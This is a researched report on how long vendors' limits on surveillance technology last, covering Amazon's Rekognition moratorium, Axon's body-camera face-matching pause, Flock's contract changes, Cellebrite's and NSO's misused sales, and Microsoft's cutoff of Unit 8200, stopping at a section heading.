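# How long vendors' limits on the use of general-purpose technology last

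## What counts as a use restriction, and when has it ended?

A use restriction is a vendor's rule on who may use its product or for what purpose. Companies attach such rules to technology that has far more uses than they are willing to allow. For example, one company sells face recognition but not to the police, another sells hacking software only to governments, and a third rents out an AI model but forbids its use in weapons. Customers, lawmakers and the people whom the technology affects often rely on these rules where no statute exists, so it matters how long they last. This is hard to determine because a rule can stay in print long after customers have begun to ignore it, or after everyone can buy the same thing from another vendor.

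These products are general-purpose capabilities, meaning technologies that serve many ends, so limits on their use must come from outside the technology. A breathalyser measures little besides alcohol on the breath, so its maker hardly needs a policy on how people use it. Face comparison software takes two photographs and estimates how likely they are to show the same person. The calculation is the same whether the face belongs to a missing child, a burglary suspect or a demonstrator, so someone has to specify which of these uses are allowed and check whether customers comply.

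### Five instruments

The loosest restriction on a product is a public pledge, in which the company announces what it will not sell, or to whom. Customers sign nothing, and the company can withdraw the pledge with another announcement. When a former employee accused Amazon of breaking a pledge on face recognition, the company's initial response was mainly that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Breaking a pledge may still carry some legal risk. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, told FedScoop for *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* that breaking Amazon's pledge would raise the question of deception.

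An acceptable use policy is the vendor's published list of forbidden uses, made part of the contract. A customer who breaks it can lose access or be sued. *Understanding Acceptable Use Policies*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns customers that a vendor that keeps its policy on a web page may be able to change it at any time without their consent or knowledge. The firm is concerned that a vendor will tighten the rules on a customer who has already paid, and it suggests clauses to prevent that. A vendor can use the same power to loosen the rules without notice, and the people those rules protect have no clause to invoke because they are not parties to the contract.

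A vendor that lets people download its product can attach a use-based licence, which is a copyright licence that lets anyone copy the work but forbids named uses. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), written for AI models and software, are a prominent family. A contract binds whoever signed it, whereas RAIL conditions also apply to later recipients, because anyone who passes on a copy must pass on the conditions too. The vendor cannot easily change the terms of copies already in circulation. Because each copy runs on someone else's machine, the vendor learns of a forbidden use only if somebody reports it. In practice, such a licence may therefore restrict use less effectively than an ordinary policy on a hosted service, even though its legal reach is greater.

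Under hosted access, the product stays on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can observe use and cut it off. For example, the service terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let it require customers to hand over material it needs to verify compliance. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaches the agreement, it can give notice and, after two business days, remove the content, or suspend the service if it cannot remove the content.

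A host can see which functions a customer uses more easily than it can see why. It can tell that a customer ran a face comparison, but the request looks the same whether the customer is looking for a missing person or a suspect. AWS also promises to search a customer's stored face data only at the customer's direction, or as needed to run the service or obey the law, which limits how much it can check for itself. To enforce a rule about purpose, a host probably has to rely on asking the customer.

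A court order can forbid a company to sell to certain buyers or for certain uses, either after a ruling or as part of a settlement that a judge approves. The company cannot lift the ban by changing its own policy, and it may be penalized for contempt if it disobeys. Such orders generally bind only the parties to the case, and many have an end date.

### Three durations

A restriction's duration can be measured from its announcement until the vendor deletes or narrows the rule, until the first known forbidden use, or until the capability is available elsewhere without the limit, whether from a rival, a thief or a free download. These periods can differ by years and can end in any order.

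The date of a first known forbidden use is the date on which an outsider found evidence, so the real first breach may be much earlier. The absence of any known breach may mean only that nobody could look. Many restrictions were still in force when last observed, so only their minimum duration is known. Statisticians call these censored cases. Leaving them out would make restrictions look shorter-lived than they are, and treating them as permanent would make restrictions look longer-lived.

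Restrictions end by several routes, which bear on different durations.

| Route | What happens | Duration it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A dated restriction runs out and the vendor does not renew it | Life of the text |
| Formal relaxation | The vendor deletes the rule, narrows it or makes exceptions | Life of the text |
| "Any lawful use" clause | A government customer gets a contract term that permits anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's policy says | Life of the text, for that customer |
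| Sale of the company | A new owner drops the rule | Life of the text |
| Breach | A customer makes a forbidden use while the restriction stands | Time to first known forbidden use |
| Leak | The product reaches people the vendor did not approve, without its consent | Time to availability elsewhere |
| Open release | Someone publishes the product or an equivalent, for instance as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | Time to availability elsewhere |
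| Substitution | A buyer gets an equivalent capability from another source without the restriction | Time to availability elsewhere |

A narrowed restriction is harder to classify than a deleted one. A deletion is obvious, but a company that removes only a few words from a rule can still point to the rule. Amazon's ban on police use of face recognition is an example of narrowing.

### Amazon's moratorium on Rekognition

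Rekognition is an image and video analysis service that AWS hosts and sells to developers. It labels objects, flags nudity or weapons, and detects and compares faces. It was controversial well before 2020. In a 2018 test, the ACLU compared members of Congress with police mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the testers had set the system's threshold too low (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). On 10 June 2020, after protests over the police killing of George Floyd began and two days after IBM said it was leaving the face recognition business, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition technology.

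In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon barred "police use" of its facial recognition technology for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. It exempted three named organisations that work on trafficking or missing children. The ban was due to lapse on 10 June 2021, but about three weeks earlier Amazon extended it indefinitely (ACLU, 2021). Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) gave the new term as "until further notice". According to the Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*, the company did not explain why it had extended the ban or say how long the extension would last.

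The latest evidence indicates that the ban is still in force. AWS kept it in the service terms dated 11 May 2026, and no later notice of its end had been found by early December. That makes it a censored case with a minimum life of five years and eleven months. The restricted product is also still on sale, which matters because a company gives up nothing by keeping a promise about a discontinued product. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, the company closed two functions, streaming video and bulk image analysis, to new customers on 30 April 2026 and left the others unchanged. Congress has not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for. In September 2026, Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that lawmakers had revived a bill to require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric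 systems.

However, the rule in the 2026 terms is much narrower than the one in the 2020 announcement. The announcement covered use of "facial recognition technology" by "police", whereas the terms cover only use of the face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". The type of exemption has also changed. The announcement exempted three named organisations, none of them a police force, while the terms exempt searches for missing persons, so a police department can itself compare faces if it is looking for a missing person.

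Within sixteen days, Amazon had moved its promise from a blog post into a contract, a stronger instrument, but had narrowed it in the process. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms did not mention the moratorium on 24 June 2020. The "criminal investigations" wording first appears in a copy from 26 June. Whether this change counts as a formal relaxation depends on the baseline. Amazon can fairly argue that a two-paragraph post was never meant as a full statement of the rule. But the post was what the public had read, and eleven months later the ACLU was still describing the wider version, a moratorium on sales to "law enforcement". If the post is the baseline, the original restriction lasted sixteen days at most.

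The difference began to matter in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had added an FBI project to its public inventory of AI uses. The entry, "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr", listed the project as being in its "initiation" phase. The FBI was customising the tool to find items containing nudity, weapons, explosives "and other identifying information". The entry did not mention face recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to that feature.

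Amazon responded that it had imposed a moratorium on police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, that it had not relaxed this, and that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. A spokesperson added that nothing in the inventory indicated that the FBI was violating the ban. As Computer Weekly explained, a customer can call the function that labels objects without having permission to call the one that detects faces, so the FBI could have run the project as described without face recognition. But Amazon did not directly answer when the magazine asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, whether the company had blocked the FBI from the face functions, and whether local police could reach those functions through the FBI.

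The terms suggest that the moratorium on use by "police departments" does not cover federal agencies. A separate clause sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of face recognition. AWS cites an FBI statement as a model for that disclosure. If the moratorium covered every agency that investigates crime, these conditions would apply to no one until it ended. AWS may have written them for after the moratorium, but the more natural reading is that federal agencies are exempt. On that reading, the FBI could compare suspects' faces without breaching the terms, though most people who read the 2020 announcement would have called that police use.

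Project Tyr does not provide a firm date for a first forbidden use. It probably did not breach the terms. It may have breached the announcement after about three and a half years, but only if the FBI used the face functions, which nobody has established.

Allegations from Britain would put the date much earlier. Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager whom the company dismissed in 2023, claims that it sold Rekognition to British law enforcement. According to documents from his case, the service had been run against millions of mugshots in the Police National Database. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and AWS denies breaching the moratorium. Biometric Update's later article, *Amazon firm*, cited Financial Times reporting that British police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement, and noted that Amazon had never publicly promised to deactivate existing police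 accounts. That reporting does not show that police compared faces in criminal investigations. Forrest's claim is for unlawful dismissal, so a tribunal could decide it without ruling on the moratorium.

Outsiders have few ways to settle such questions. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the FBI's entries in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory list about fifty AI uses, including face recognition. Such a list doesn't show which functions an agency calls or why. Amazon is better placed to know, but when a shareholder group asked its board to report on "instances of misalignment" between its responsible-AI policies and its sales, the company planned to keep the proposal from a vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). The absence of a confirmed breach is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

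Availability from other vendors is much easier to date. When Amazon banned police from using its face recognition in June 2020, specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC were already selling the technology to police, so the time to substitution was zero. When Amazon extended the ban in 2021, the ACLU called the threat from police face recognition "identical" to the year before and asked legislatures to end police use regardless of which company sold it.

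The moratorium has thus lasted at least nearly six years, or sixteen days, or no time at all, depending on the measure, and each measure suits a different purpose. An investor or employee who wants to know whether Amazon supplies police investigations will care about the moratorium's text and any breaches of it. Someone worried about wrongful arrest after a false match has little reason to care whose software produced the match, and will care more about whether police could get such software elsewhere. The ban may still have affected policing if departments found the alternatives more expensive or harder to use, but showing this would require purchasing records.

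## How long do bans on police face recognition last?

Axon Enterprise, which makes police body cameras, ruled out face matching on them in June 2019, a year before Amazon's moratorium. In December 2025 it began testing face matching on officers' cameras in Edmonton, Canada. By that count, the ban lasted nearly six and a half years. But Axon's chief executive describes the 2019 decision as a pause and the trial as research. If both descriptions are right, the company may not have broken its word.

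Axon's ban probably had more practical effect than Amazon's. In 2019 Axon supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest US police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. Police forces that Amazon turned away could buy face recognition from a specialist firm, but a force already using Axon body cameras might have had to replace them to get cameras with that feature. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that Edmonton's police said they were the first department to deploy body cameras with face recognition. If they were right, no department had deployed a rival's version in the six years after Axon's ban.

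### The ethics board's conditions

Axon set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for police. The board's eleven members came from fields such as computer science, law enforcement and civil liberties, and they could not approve or veto products. At early meetings, Axon argued that it could not dictate how police used its products or monitor them for misuse. The board disagreed and urged the company to design products that police could not easily misuse and that outsiders could audit.

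The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) objected to face matching, the kind of face recognition that compares a face with a database of known people. The board supported software Axon was already developing to detect and track faces in video so that police could redact footage before releasing it.

The board's main reason was that face matching performed "quite poorly" on body cameras. Companies often advertised 99 per cent accuracy, which the board considered meaningless unless they also specified the distance, lighting, angle and whether the camera was moving. Error rates were also higher for people of colour than for white people, for women than for men, and for the young than for the old. The board called this "a complete non-starter" because policing already had racial disparities.

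The board worried even about accurate software, because a police force might buy it for one purpose and then use it for others. It refused to endorse any system that users could completely customise, and wanted the vendor to restrict the system's functions at the time of sale. The board also wanted evidence of benefit before anyone developed a product, and an open, democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted one.

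The board wrote that police should not deploy the technology until it performed "with far greater accuracy" and equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board would return to the question of whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical only after the technology met these minimum conditions.

### What Axon promised

The board asked Axon to commit "not to proceed with the development of face matching products", including on body cameras and in its evidence-storage service. The Policing Project, the New York University group that helped run the board, wrote that "Axon agreed to this". Biometric Update described a narrower commitment not to commercialise face matching on Axon's body cameras. TriplePundit, a business news site, reported in 2019 that Axon thought the technology deserved further research, would keep evaluating it and had promised to keep the board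 informed.

All of these versions rule out selling body cameras that match faces, and Axon openly reserved the right to do research. A field trial would break a promise not to develop face-matching products or add them to cameras, but would arguably be allowed under a promise not to commercialise them. As with Amazon, how long the restriction lasts depends on which wording one takes as the baseline.

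On the day Axon announced the Edmonton trial, its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, published *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Axon had "paused" in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and had continued laboratory research since then. He called the trial "early-stage field research" and "not a launch".

The word "pause" is fair, since the board expected to revisit the question as the technology improved. Barry Friedman, a law professor who later chaired the board, said in 2019 that fixing the accuracy problem "could be years", which implies that he also expected the question to come back. TriplePundit used the word in 2019, and the digital rights group EFF, which opposes the trial, uses it too. The laboratory research is also hard to fault, since the board had recommended that Axon work with independent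 researchers on making algorithms perform equally well for everyone.

It is harder to say who had the authority to end the pause. The board had said it would reconsider the matter once the technology met its conditions. But in 2022 Friedman and seven other members resigned in protest over Axon's plans for a drone carrying a Taser, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon now has an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and Smith wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" it, which doesn't mean that the council approved the trial. In effect, Axon made its promise on the board's advice and ended the pause after most of the members who could have held it to that advice had left.

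### The trial in Edmonton

The cameras went into use on 3 December 2025, the day after the announcement. Up to 50 officers wore them, in daylight only, and the police planned to finish at the end of the month. The software checked the faces of people within 13 feet (about four metres) of an officer against two lists. One held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged under headings such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk". The other held 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

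Officers received no alerts on patrol. Colleagues trained in face recognition reviewed possible matches later, and the police said they would delete images that matched nobody. They also said the system was for investigations and calls, so officers should not have been scanning crowds as they walked through them. However, the software searched the list whenever an officer switched on recording, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Whether officers kept to that limit therefore depended on when they chose to record.

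The trial resembled one of three uses that the board had discussed in 2019 as potentially less controversial, which was finding a "small subset" of people on a local "most wanted" list. The board had not approved even that use, and Edmonton's two lists together held 7,065 people. A longer list produces more false matches because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If, for example, it wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a list of ten people would produce a false match for about one passer-by in 100,000, and a list of 7,065 would produce one for about one in 140.

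Smith wrote that Axon tunes the system to make false matches extremely rare, even if it then misses some people on the list. The board had preferred broadly the same trade-off for law enforcement, where a false match could lead an officer to expect a hostile encounter with an innocent person. The trial meets the board's other conditions less well.

| Board's condition in 2019 | Position when the trial began |
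|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy on body cameras | Smith reported significant improvement but gave no error rates |
| Equal performance across races, genders and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefit before development | Axon was running the trial partly to learn whether there was a benefit |
| Functions restricted at the time of sale | Each police agency sets its own watch list |
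| Open, democratic process before adoption | The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September; the police announced it a day before the cameras went into use |

The board's condition that Axon had most clearly not met, by its own account, was equal performance across groups. Smith's six principles for the new work call for a very low overall rate of misidentification, human review and transparency, and the post promises "a focus on equity", but none of the principles requires the error rate to be the same for different groups.

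In Axon's favour, the board had asked how well face matching works on a moving camera in bad light, and laboratory tests can answer that only in part. No one could say that the technology met the standard without a field test. Patrol officers also did not see the results, so a false match could not lead directly to a stop.

Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but he objected that Axon and the police had gone ahead without public debate, expert vetting or clear evidence of benefit. He wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations, and he did not think police agencies, much less vendors, should make the decision alone. "They found an agency willing to go ahead", he said. His argument seems the stronger one, because if the trial was meant to show that the 2019 conditions no longer stood in the way, people outside the company needed to see the results. At the outset,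 Axon would not even name the firm that supplied the face recognition software.

Smith said Axon chose Edmonton because its police already used face recognition in their own operations, and because testing outside the United States would inform "future evaluations, including within the United States". Axon thus relaxed its restriction first for a willing customer that already used the technology, and it told American police forces that they might get it later.

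### What happened in 2026

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, had objected from the start. The police sent her office a privacy impact assessment on the day of the announcement. They argued that the regulations required them only to submit it, and she replied that the law has "no exception" for pilots, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported. Her review was still under way in mid-April, more than three months after the trial was due to end, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

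That month, documents obtained by CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, showed that the software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Axon had withheld this and other details. Essex Police, an English force, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software for live face recognition after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias, although Corsight had also earned a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment. The use of an outside supplier shows a weakness in any promise not to develop a technology, because a company can literally keep the promise and still buy the technology from someone else.

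A "critical fault" stopped the trial's face matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January. Biometric Update could not confirm whether they got them. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada. The chair of the police commission, Ben Henderson, disagreed about the law. He expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further step.

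Axon has since brought out other AI products without face matching. In its first-quarter results, Axon (2026) said that Axon Vision, a new system for fixed cameras, "does not use facial recognition". On 24 October, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and room for "future AI features". The more expensive version can scan a driving licence and check for warrants within seconds. When someone hands over a licence, this gives officers some of what the Edmonton watch list was supposed to provide, without comparing faces.

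The announcement of the new camera does not mention face matching, so the narrow promise not to sell the feature on body cameras appears to have lasted more than seven years, until at least late October 2026. The broad promise not to develop it or add it to cameras ended in December 2025 at the latest.

### Bans with and without an end condition

Amazon first set an end date for its ban and hoped Congress would pass a law. With no law in place, it extended the ban. Axon tied its ban to a performance standard, but went ahead with its trial even though at least one of the board's central conditions had not been met.

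One possible reason is that anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, whereas only the vendor and its partners may know how often a system fails. A vendor that holds the test results can say the technology has improved enough to move to the next stage, and can present the move as keeping its promise. Smith did so when he wrote that Axon still believed what it had said in 2019. But two cases are too few to confirm this explanation, and the companies differ in other ways. Axon's core customers are police forces, which by Smith's account wanted the feature, while Amazon sells cloud computing to almost everyone.

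A condition is still useful to critics. Friedman could ask for evidence of better accuracy because the board had stated in 2019 what the technology would have to achieve. Nobody can make the same demand of Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras. Motorola told the Associated Press that it could build face recognition into its cameras but had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification". It cited its ethical principles and did not rule out using the feature in future. Because Motorola set no date or test, it could start selling the feature at any time without contradicting itself. The phrase "proactive identification" may also leave room for comparing faces after an incident. If Axon starts selling face matching, Motorola will have a commercial reason to follow.

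A regulator can set an end date that the company cannot change. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, after false matches led staff to harass customers and throw them out of stores. Rite Aid was a user of the technology rather than a vendor. Better software alone would not entitle it to resume early, and the ban has a known end even if the software does not improve.

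### Changing the standard terms

Axon ended its pause with a blog post and a press conference, so journalists and regulators could respond within days. Edits to a standard contract attract much less attention. Flock Safety, whose cameras read vehicle number plates for police and local governments, widened its own rights by editing its standard contract in the seven months before 16 February 2026. Its product is different, but police forces buy it for similar reasons, and the same method would work equally well for a face recognition vendor.

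Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, compared the versions and found that the February terms dropped the sentence "Flock does not own and shall not sell Customer Data." A customer who signs the new contract can no longer point to that promise if Flock sells data, though the deletion does not prove that it does or plans to.

The new terms also give Flock a "perpetual" right to use customer data to "support and improve" its services, even after a customer leaves. If a town put up cameras to find stolen cars, Flock may still be using the data to improve its products years after the council voted to take the cameras down. Flock also gained the exclusive right to decide how, when and in what format customers can access their data. HaveIBeenFlocked, a website critical of the company, reports that customers appear to receive low-resolution copies without details such as time stamps. If so,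 a town would find it harder to check how its own police had used the system.

The same revision made it harder for customers to escape the worse terms by leaving, even for a town whose council votes against the contract or declines to fund it. Nearly 50 cities did one or the other in the previous year. HaveIBeenFlocked and IPVM, a security research service, brought the changes to public notice. Towns with older signed contracts may keep the earlier promises until they renew, in which case the ban on selling data will end at different times in different towns.

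## Do approved customers keep to the approved uses?

Amazon, Axon and Flock each changed or reinterpreted their own rules. A restriction can also fail with its wording unchanged, if an approved customer uses the product for something the contract forbids. Companies that sell phone-hacking tools to governments face this risk with every sale, because the same tool works on a murder suspect's phone and a journalist's.

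### How a vetted sale works

Before the sale, the vendor may need an export licence from its own government, and it does its own human rights review of whether the buyer is likely to misuse the product. The contract lists the permitted purposes, may let the vendor audit the customer's use, and usually lets the vendor terminate if the customer breaks the terms. Only audits and termination are based on what the customer actually does, because the licence and the review come before any use and depend on the customer's record and promises.

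Cellebrite, an Israeli company, has published an outline of its procedure for vetting customers. Its main product, the Universal Forensic Extraction Device (UFED), unlocks phones that the police already have and copies their contents. Cellebrite says that it examines a buyer's human rights record, refuses countries under US, EU, UK or Israeli sanctions, and takes advice from a compliance officer and an ethics committee. Its licence requires a warrant or the owner's consent. Cellebrite (2024) added that it reviews each country every year and that since 2020 it has stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries. By that count, the company does give up business, but it had already sold to customers in all of those countries before deciding to leave.

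The company has not explained in any detail how it reaches these decisions. In January 2026 Citizen Lab (2026) asked the company what checks it had made before, during and after its sales to Jordanian agencies, and whether it would publish its criteria.

Once the police have the device, the vendor sees little of how they use it. Cellebrite says it neither holds customers' data nor has access to it. It also says its devices track every interaction with the data, so an audit is possible, but the customer presumably keeps those records. Even a complete log might show only that an officer unlocked a certain phone at a certain time, so Cellebrite, like AWS, would have to ask the customer why.

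Cellebrite has some power to cut customers off. It can disable "connected technology", and since March 2021 it has been able to stop an internet-connected UFED from working when the licence expires. It may not be able to cut off a customer that keeps its device offline.

### Serbia

Norway and a United Nations agency, UNOPS, had a chance to vet Serbia's interior ministry, as did Cellebrite. Norway paid for the ministry's UFED equipment under a grant to help it fight organised crime, and UNOPS bought it. In 2018 Norway halted the delivery for fear that sensitive data would fall into the wrong hands. It allowed the delivery once the ministry promised to cooperate on information security, and UNOPS delivered the equipment on 21 June 2019. The ministry had the training part of the grant cancelled. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) concluded that neither Norway nor UNOPS had adequately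 assessed the risk to human rights.

On 21 February 2024 Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, an independent journalist, to a station after what looked like a routine traffic stop. He switched off his phone and left it at reception, as the officers asked. Nobody asked for his passcode or told him about a search. When he got the phone back, its data and wi-fi were off, so he asked Amnesty to examine it.

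Amnesty International reconstructed the events from traces on the phone. UFED began breaking into the phone at about 11:31 and had unlocked it by 11:53. By 12:40 the phone was running spyware that could collect personal data and turn on the microphone or camera. A few minutes later someone loaded another Cellebrite program, probably to copy the phone's contents. Amnesty named the spyware NoviSpy and linked it to Serbia's Security Information Agency, the BIA.

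Cellebrite replied that its software does not install malware. Amnesty had not found a UFED feature that installs malware, but anyone holding an unlocked phone can install an app by hand.

Another Serbian case suggests that Cellebrite's UFED tool made a difference. In August 2024 a BIA officer took an environmental activist's unlocked phone out of an interview. Someone then tried at least twice to install an untrusted app, but Android required a PIN or fingerprint, and the attempts apparently failed. With UFED, officers could recover or bypass the code. Serbian authorities had used or bought spyware from several other companies over the past decade, so losing Cellebrite would not have ended their surveillance, but it might have made it much harder to install apps on phones they had taken.

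The first breach may have come two months before Milanov's traffic stop. On 17 December 2023, police took Ivan Bjelić, an activist against lithium mining, off a bus, showed him a written order to unlock his phone and used UFED to gain full access to it. They found nothing incriminating and released him without charge. Amnesty accepts that the search may have been legal in Serbia, but argues that using accusations of terrorism and sedition to search a peaceful protester's phone can never be legitimate.

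If the test is a warrant or consent, Bjelić's search probably passed and Milanov's failed. A government customer can often meet such a test by passing a law or getting an order from a friendly court. Cellebrite's policy also mentions international law and the company's own values, which would let it object to a search that local law allows, but it would have to put its own judgment above that of the courts in the country it sells to.

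Amnesty wrote to Cellebrite in September 2024 and published its report on 16 December. Cellebrite promised to investigate. Nine days after publication, Serbian authorities detained a student activist, and Amnesty later found that they had used Cellebrite's tool on the activist's phone too, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025). On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite said it had decided to "stop the use of our products by the relevant customers at this time". *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) described this as a suspension of the whole country, but the company's statement did not name the agencies.

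The suspension may have been brief or partial. In April 2025 the interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences, valid until mid-2026. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found the purchase in procurement records, and SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* relayed the finding. The ministry bought the licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year contract that it had put out to tender in 2022. The purchase does not prove that the software worked. Cellebrite may have barred only particular units or lifted the suspension, or the reseller may have sold the licences without Cellebrite's approval. Outsiders can't tell which, because Cellebrite never said which customers it had suspended.

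### Cutting off a customer that keeps the device

In September 2020 Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, petitioned a Tel Aviv court over Cellebrite's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, the agency that investigates many of the Kremlin's opponents. He and the newspaper Haaretz revealed that the committee had used Cellebrite's tools more than 26,000 times, according to Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026). On 18 March 2021 Cellebrite announced that it was ending sales to Russia immediately.

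Three months later, on or around 17 June, Russian officials used UFED on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist they had pulled off a plane in St Petersburg. The evidence is unusually strong because Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found traces of the tool on his phone, and a Russian interior ministry report that Pivovarov received during his prosecution names the product. Officials had searched his devices for political topics and for the names of his partner and other opposition figures. A court sentenced him to four years in prison under a law that the European Court of Human Rights later found incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

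Ending the contract stopped official updates, but much of UFED still works without them. The system has also had an offline mode, so a shutdown command might never reach it. In June 2026 Cellebrite replied that any Russian use since March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that the old equipment no longer worked on modern phones.

This is partly right, because UFED relies on flaws in phone software that manufacturers later fix. For example, Amnesty's work in Serbia helped Google identify a flaw that UFED exploited, and the chipmaker Qualcomm patched it in October 2024. An old UFED device therefore becomes less useful each year. But this did not protect Pivovarov, because officials opened his phone just three months after the cut-off.

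Obsolescence also depends on the customer getting no updates. First Department, a Russian human rights organisation, suggested in 2024 that Russian officials may have obtained updates years after Cellebrite left Russia. That is less certain than the Pivovarov case, but the updates could plausibly have come through resellers. Citizen Lab cites reports that resellers supplied Hong Kong's authorities with Cellebrite tools and updates after the company withdrew.

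Cellebrite now says it is moving all customers to annual licences, and that a device will stop working as soon as its licence expires. This should limit unauthorised use to about a year after Cellebrite cuts off a customer, provided that the expiry also takes effect offline and no reseller renews the licence.

Forensic proof of misuse doesn't always lead the vendor to cut off a customer. Citizen Lab found that Cellebrite had ended contracts in Serbia, Russia, Belarus, Bangladesh, Hong Kong and China, but apparently not in Kenya or Jordan, where the evidence was of the same kind. According to Citizen Lab's *Cellebrite*, the Kenyan authorities used the company's phone-unlocking tool on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, an opposition figure, after his arrest in July 2025. *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* reports that the company said of Jordan that substantiated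 misuse would lead to "immediate disablement", but did not commit to investigating, and that it did not comment on Kenya. A termination clause allows the vendor to cut off a customer but does not oblige it to, and a victim cannot enforce the clause.

### Pegasus and the WhatsApp injunction

NSO Group, another Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that infects phones remotely, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that it has ended contracts over misuse. It seldom names its customers. When Amnesty found Serbian activists among the targets, NSO could not confirm whether Serbia was a customer. Outsiders who don't know the date of a sale cannot measure how long the customer kept to the rules.

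Some known targets are very hard to reconcile with the stated purpose. Stelios Kouloglou, a Member of the European Parliament, sat on the committee that investigated Pegasus and other spyware. Citizen Lab found that someone hacked him with Pegasus during that time and could have accessed the committee's confidential documents.

The strongest limit on NSO came from a court. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued over the use of Pegasus against 1,400 of its users in 2019. In October 2025 a US federal judge, Phyllis Hamilton, barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. She also ruled that the jury's punitive award of $167 million was excessive and cut the damages to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The injunction is simpler to apply than a purpose clause because the court only has to decide whether NSO targeted WhatsApp's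 users, not whether those users were terrorists or journalists.

In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt and said Meta had disrupted new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta security engineer had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that the company associated with NSO's testing. Judge Hamilton refused the request on 16 October (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). The judge wanted "clear and convincing evidence" and said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave.

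WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detects spyware because they would help NSO and others avoid detection. Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Her concern is reasonable, but a court also has good reason not to punish a company on evidence nobody can test. The ruling does not settle whether NSO broke the injunction within eight months or has obeyed it throughout.

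In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake in the company. But the injunction remained in force after the October ruling, and NSO was still on a US government blacklist in June 2026.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A vendor that hosts the product can end access much faster. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Microsoft's cloud since 2022 to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used, and said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content.

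Unlike Cellebrite, Microsoft had no device to retrieve and no offline mode to deal with, but it still acted only after journalists had described what the unit was doing. Its promise not to read customers' content limits what it can check, as a similar promise does for AWS. A customer that loses its account can also move the data to another provider.

### Who finds the breach, and how long it takes

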